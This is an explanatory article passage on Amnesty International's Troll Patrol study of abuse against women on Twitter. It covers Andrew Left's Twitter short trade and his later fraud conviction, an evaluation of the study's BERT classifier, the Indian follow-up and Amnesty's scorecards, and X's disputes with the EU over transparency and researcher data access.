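On 20 December Left tweeted that Twitter had become the "Harvey Weinstein of social media", after the film producer whom many women had accused of sexual abuse. He set a target price of $20, when the shares traded at about $31, and wrote that neither investors nor the advertising industry could ignore Amnesty's study. He thought Twitter would have to clean up the site, which would quickly affect its number of monthly users.

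The study offered little support for that last step, because Amnesty counted abusive tweets and did not publish how many accounts had sent them. Left could not use it to work out how many users Twitter would lose by enforcing its rules.

Twitter's shares fell about 11% that day. The wider market fell too, so Left's note cannot explain the whole drop. A month later he reversed his view of the company.

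According to the federal indictment, *United States of America v. Andrew Left* (US Department of Justice, 2024), Left had a short position of about 145,000 Twitter shares and put options on more than 1.2 million shares before he posted the tweet. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the market price falls. The indictment says Left's options expired the day after the tweet, and that he had entered orders to sell them about ten minutes before he posted it.

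Within one trading day, Left had closed all his short positions in Twitter at share prices between $28 and $30. Those prices were 3% to 10% below the price at the time of the tweet, but well above his $20 target. Prosecutors put his profit at $2 million or more. In private messages that day, Left wrote that every news outlet was calling him, and a business partner praised the Weinstein comparison.

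### Left's conviction

The grand jury charged Left over the Twitter trade in Count Eight, one of 17 securities fraud counts that each concerned a single company. It also charged him with an overall scheme to defraud investors and with lying to a federal investigator. He pleaded not guilty.

On 1 June 2026 a jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left on 13 of the 17 counts before it. These were the scheme count and 12 of the 16 counts tied to particular trades, according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. One of the original 17 trading counts had therefore not reached the jury, and the charge of lying had been removed from the case just before the trial.

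It is unclear whether the jury convicted Left on the count involving Twitter. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* reports four acquittals without naming the companies. Stocktwits' *The Short Seller Who Took On GameStop Just Got Convicted Of Fraud* names seven companies among the convictions and two among the acquittals, but Twitter is in neither group. If those names are right, Twitter is one of eight companies whose outcomes are unknown. Of the eight counts involving those companies, five ended in conviction, two ended in acquittal, and one never reached the jury.

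Even a conviction on the Twitter count would not reflect on Amnesty's research. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) explains that the government did not base its case on Left's reports being untrue. The government argued that he misled his followers by hiding his plan to close his positions soon after publishing. Left told reporters that the case was an attack on free speech and that the jury had got it wrong, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026).

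Left's lawyer asked for a mistrial because the jurors had filled in an outdated verdict form, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026). The form still included the charge of lying to an investigator, and the jurors had found him guilty of that as well. The judge said she would rule on the request later.

As of 25 August 2026, Left was due to be sentenced on 31 August and intended to appeal afterwards, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, told the magazine that the judge's instructions gave Left valid grounds for appeal. She had let the jury consider whether Left should have disclosed his plan to close his positions. Block thought that duty applied to companies issuing shares, not to commentators.

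## Demands for transparency and what followed, 2018 to 2026

Left expected the study to force Twitter to clean up its site. Amnesty's narrower demand was that the company publish how much abuse users reported and how it responded.

Twitter had refused to publish data on reports of abuse before the study began. In March 2018 the company argued that such data "is not informative" because people often misuse the reporting tools, according to Amnesty International's *Twitter fails to protect women's human rights*. Amnesty replied that Twitter could publish an explanation alongside the numbers. Misuse is a real problem, since a hostile crowd can also report the woman it is targeting. But figures on how many reports Twitter upheld would help readers judge how serious the misuse was.

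Amnesty's requests covered five subjects:

- reports of abuse by category, and how many Twitter upheld
- the average time moderators took to respond
- appeals, and how many decisions Twitter reversed
- the number of moderators for each region and language
- how automated systems detected abuse, including their training data and error rates

### Twitter's report of December 2018

On 12 December 2018, six days before Amnesty released Troll Patrol, Twitter added a section on rule enforcement to its transparency report. Users had reported 2.8 million accounts for abuse, and Twitter had acted on about 248,000 of them, or 9%.

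Amnesty International welcomed the new section, which was one of its key recommendations, but found it insufficient. Twitter had sorted the reports into only two categories, "abuse" and "hateful conduct". It gave no response times, appeal results or numbers of moderators. It also counted accounts rather than tweets, so an account that sent a thousand threats counted the same as one that sent a single insult.

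The 9% is also a poor measure of how well Twitter enforced its rules. The other 91% could include accounts that moderators had cleared, accounts that users had reported in bad faith, and accounts that nobody at Twitter had looked at. Amnesty could not use the published figures to tell these groups apart.

### The study's own classifier

Amnesty could draw on experience to explain its request about algorithms, because Element AI had trained a classifier on the volunteers' labels. The team first used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to turn each tweet into 768 numbers reflecting its words and their context. BERT's vocabulary lacked some abusive words, so the team added a second component whose word list combined 1,300 "possibly abusive" words from a public list with the 1,000 words most typical of abusive tweets in the training data. A small network then combined the two components'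 outputs and classified the tweet as abusive or not.

Delisle and colleagues tested several classifiers against the experts' labels, the same way they had tested the volunteers. One was Perspective, a public tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. The last column is recall divided by precision.

| | Precision | Recall | Tweets marked for every 100 the experts marked |
|---|---|---|---|
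| Naive Bayes classifier from 2017 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 68 |
| Perspective | 0.29 | 0.52 | 179 |
| Element AI's BERT classifier | 0.50 | 0.44 | 88 |
| Majority of three volunteers | 0.41 | 0.53 | 129 |

The BERT classifier did about as well as the volunteers. It wrongly flagged fewer tweets but missed more of those the experts marked.

With the precision of 0.50 and recall of 0.44 given in the table, the classifier would mark about 1 in 16 tweets, slightly fewer than the 1 in 14 that the experts marked. Amnesty wrote in the findings that the classifier was about 50% accurate, "meaning" that it marked 2 in every 14. That would follow from a precision of 50% only if the classifier also found every tweet the experts marked, and it found fewer than half of them.

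Amnesty's figure could still be right for a different setting of the same classifier. The classifier gives each tweet a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a tweet counts as abusive. Delisle and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each comparison. At the threshold that best matched the volunteers' labels, precision was 0.35 and recall was 0.57, so the classifier marked about 1.6 times as many tweets as abusive as the volunteers did. The volunteers marked about 1.3 times as many as the experts. Together, these ratios imply that the classifier marked about 2.1 times as many tweets as the experts, or roughly 2 tweets in 14.

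If that is where the figure came from, Amnesty combined the precision at one threshold with the number of tweets marked at another. An operator can more than double the number of marked tweets by moving the threshold, without changing the model. Amnesty wanted platforms to publish such choices, along with their training data and methods.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The language models of 2026 are far more capable than BERT, and can apply a written definition of abuse without learning from thousands of labelled tweets. But the study's three experts often disagreed about which tweets were abusive, and no classifier, however capable, can match all of them when they do. An accuracy figure from a platform therefore means little unless the platform also explains who labelled the test data and how much they agreed.

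### Troll Patrol India

Amnesty International India published its own version of the study in January 2020. It examined tweets mentioning 95 women politicians from March to May 2019, around the general election. For the published figures, the analysts drew 114,716 tweets at random from about 7 million, without enriching the sample. The 1,912 volunteers came from 82 countries, and the tweets were in nine languages.

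Based on the volunteers' labels, 10.5% of mentions were problematic and 3.3% were abusive, a combined 13.8%, or about a million mentions in three months. The combined rate was nearly twice the 7.1% in the British and American study, and the abusive share was more than two and a half times as high.

Amnesty International India concluded that Indian politicians experienced substantially more abuse than those in the 2018 study, though it noted that its own study covered a shorter period during an election. Deleted tweets may also account for part of the difference. Volunteers finished labelling the Indian tweets on 8 August 2019, so the analysts must have collected every tweet within about five months of its posting. For the 2018 study, Amnesty collected some tweets more than a year after people had posted them, which gave Twitter and its users longer to delete abusive ones.

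Muslim women received 55.5% more problematic or abusive content than women of other religions. The study also reported that they received 94.1% more ethnic or religious slurs, but this figure appears to compare slurs as a share of problematic or abusive content, not of all mentions. Such slurs appeared in 26.4% of this content for Muslim women and 13.7% for Hindu women. If the 55.5% is a rate per mention, slurs were roughly three times as common in mentions of Muslim women as in mentions of women of other religions.

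Caste-based abuse made up 8.6% of the abuse received by women from marginalised castes and 5.4% of that received by other women, a relative difference of 59%. One prominent politician received far more of these slurs than the others, so the gap may reflect little of what the others experienced. Volunteers also put 74.1% of problematic or abusive content in the "other" category, compared with 19.9% under sexism or misogyny, so the named types did not describe most of the hostility.

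### The Twitter Scorecards

In September 2020 Amnesty International condensed its recommendations to Twitter into ten and graded the company on each. It judged one implemented, six in progress and three not implemented. The second edition of its *Twitter Scorecard*, from 2021, listed one as implemented, seven as in progress and two as not implemented.

"In progress" was an easy grade to get. Most recommendations had several parts, and any progress on any part was enough. The one implemented recommendation was for clearer guidance to users on how to appeal. Four of the ten asked for the kinds of data Amnesty had wanted in 2018:

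| Recommendation | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of abuse, by type, region and verified status | In progress | In progress |
| Moderators' numbers, training and response times | Not implemented | Not implemented |
| Number and outcome of appeals | Not implemented | Not implemented |
| How automated detection works | Not implemented | In progress |

Only the last of these grades changed. Twitter had expanded a team working on the ethics of machine learning and published tests for racial and gender bias in its image-cropping algorithm, but Amnesty still found no public information on the data, accuracy or bias of the systems that detected abuse of women.

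Twitter credited Amnesty with one change. In a letter of 29 November 2019, Twitter's Indian office wrote that "at Amnesty's request" the transparency report now broke down user reports and enforcement by policy. The office attributed the change to this request, which Amnesty had been making since January 2018, rather than to the Troll Patrol findings.

Twitter objected to some of the other demands. It argued that the number of moderators was not a useful measure because it left out technology and favoured the largest companies. Amnesty replied that the number would show whether Twitter had enough people to cover each language and to check automated decisions. Both arguments have some merit, but Twitter's is better suited to comparisons between companies and does not explain why users should not know how many moderators read their language.

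On data by country, Twitter warned that abusers hide their locations and that people often report tweets from abroad. Amnesty pointed out that it wanted the location of the people reporting abuse, not of those accused. Twitter also thought its grade on appeals should be "in progress", since it told individual users about their appeals in the app. Amnesty kept the lower grade because these messages do not show how often Twitter reversed its decisions overall.

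Even complete figures on user reports would miss some abuse. Two of the six women Amnesty interviewed again in 2021, Erin Matson and Renee Bracey Sherman, had stopped reporting abusive tweets because they thought it achieved nothing. Bracey Sherman had instead blocked more than 17,000 accounts with third-party tools. If many women stopped reporting abuse, the number of reports would fall while the abuse continued.

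In Amnesty's 2017 poll of American women, 33% said they had experienced online abuse or harassment at least once, compared with 23% of the American women Twitter users it polled in 2021. Amnesty found some sign of improvement in these results, but some of the drop must come from differences between the two polls or their respondents, because the share of a group who have ever experienced abuse can fall only if the group's members or their answers change. Of the women polled in 2021, 59% thought Twitter's handling of abuse had stayed the same, 23% thought it had got worse and 18% thought it had got better.

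### A share of views and a share of mentions

In its September 2021 letter to Amnesty, Twitter gave a much smaller measure of the problem. It said that tweets that broke its rules had received less than 0.1% of all views worldwide in the second half of 2020. Twitter had removed 3.8 million such tweets, 77% of them before they reached 100 views.

Twitter's figure covers only tweets that broke its rules, so the fair comparison is with the roughly 1.3% of mentions that were abusive in Amnesty's study. Even then, the measures differ because Twitter's denominator was every view of every tweet, on any subject, while Amnesty looked only at tweets mentioning women in public life.

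Counting views instead of tweets can greatly change the result for the same set of tweets. Suppose 13 of 1,000 tweets are abusive and have 50 views each, while the other 987 average 1,000 views. The abusive ones are then 1.3% of the tweets but only 0.07% of the views. Few people may read a hostile reply, but the woman it names probably will. Twitter's measure describes what an average reader sees, and Amnesty's is closer to what the women receive.

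Twitter also counted views only of tweets it had identified and removed, while Amnesty counted tweets that were still online. If Twitter missed more abuse, it would report a lower share of views, so the figure can't show how much abuse the company failed to find.

Twitter's enforcement figures have a similar weakness. The company acted on 142% more accounts for abuse and harassment in that half-year than in the previous one. It attributed the increase to better detection, but a rise in abuse could also have caused it.

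### X and the European rules

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. The company then published no full transparency report until September 2024. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that it also dismantled Twitter's free data programme for researchers and directed rejected applicants to paid access. Paid access to equivalent data cost at least $5,000 a month.

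By then the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, required the largest platforms to publish much of what Amnesty had asked for. Under Articles 15 and 42, they must report notices of illegal content by type, the median time taken to act on them, complaints and reversed decisions, the accuracy of automated moderation, and the number of moderators for each EU language. These duties apply to services in the EU and do not require separate figures on the abuse of women.

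Article 40(12) of the Act gives qualified researchers access to data that anyone can see on a platform. It took effect in 2023, but for the first five months X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three part-time employees handled them, and some applicants waited more than a month for a reply.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined X €120 million. A third of this was for obstructing researchers, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive. X had 90 working days to fix the problems with advertising and research data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

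Researchers also went to court. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, first sued X for access to data on the German election. Heise's *Data access for researchers* reports that a court ordered X to provide access but lifted the order after a hearing in May 2025. The judges accepted that the group could rely on the Act but decided that it had not shown enough urgency.

The group then applied for data on the Hungarian election. X refused on 12 December 2025, and this time the group sued five days later. The regional court rejected the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to the Berlin Court of Appeal's ruling (2026). The group appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered X to provide access. The order took immediate effect and covered information such as the reach of posts about the election, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data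 access for Hungary election research* (2026).

Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for the two organisations behind the case, explain the ruling's wider importance in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026). The court held that researchers have a right to data that they can enforce themselves, and that they can sue where they are based rather than in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters. It rejected X's arguments that the group was an activist organisation and that only individuals could be researchers, which matters for a campaigning organisation like Amnesty. However, other German courts do not have to follow the decision.

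X challenged the fine. Brandstätter and Crofts (2026) report in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* that the EU's General Court registered three cases on 16 February 2026, including one by Musk himself. On 24 September the American government asked to intervene on X's side, arguing that the Commission had overreached by holding Musk and his other companies liable, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The Commission said the next day that it would defend the fine in court, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

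X agreed to changes despite the dispute. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 16 July, gives X six months, until mid-January 2027, to make them, after which X must submit an independent audit. X promised to screen applications faster, provide public data free of charge and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting posts from the site). The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

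### Whether an outside group could repeat the study

Nobody could now repeat the 2017 study exactly, because more of the tweets will have disappeared. The volunteers' labels would still be useful for testing newer classifiers. Delisle and colleagues wrote that Amnesty intended to publish as much of the dataset as possible, including at least the tweets' web addresses and labels. It is unclear whether Amnesty did so. Even with the addresses, a researcher would have to retrieve the text from X, where only some of the tweets remain.

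Element AI no longer exists as an independent company. ServiceNow, an American business software firm, agreed to buy it in November 2020. It is unclear what happened to the AI for Good team after the sale.

A group could study a new period by paying X for data or by applying for free access under the European rules. An application to study the original selection of British and American women would probably fail, because the research must help explain risks in the EU. A study of women politicians in EU countries would have a better chance, and it could include British and American women for comparison, since the Commission accepts a wider geographical scope where this strengthens the research. The researchers would have to be independent of commercial interests, which could be an obstacle for a company in Element AI's role, but they would not need to be based in the EU or belong to a university.

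European access could remove one of the study's main weaknesses, its lack of data on deleted tweets. The Act covers real-time data where this is technically possible, so researchers could collect tweets before X or its users deleted them. They could then measure how much abuse disappeared and how quickly.

If X refused, the Berlin ruling would help, but perhaps not quickly. Democracy Reporting International won an urgent order because an election was approaching. Researchers studying abuse over an ordinary year would have no such deadline, so they might have to go through a full trial.
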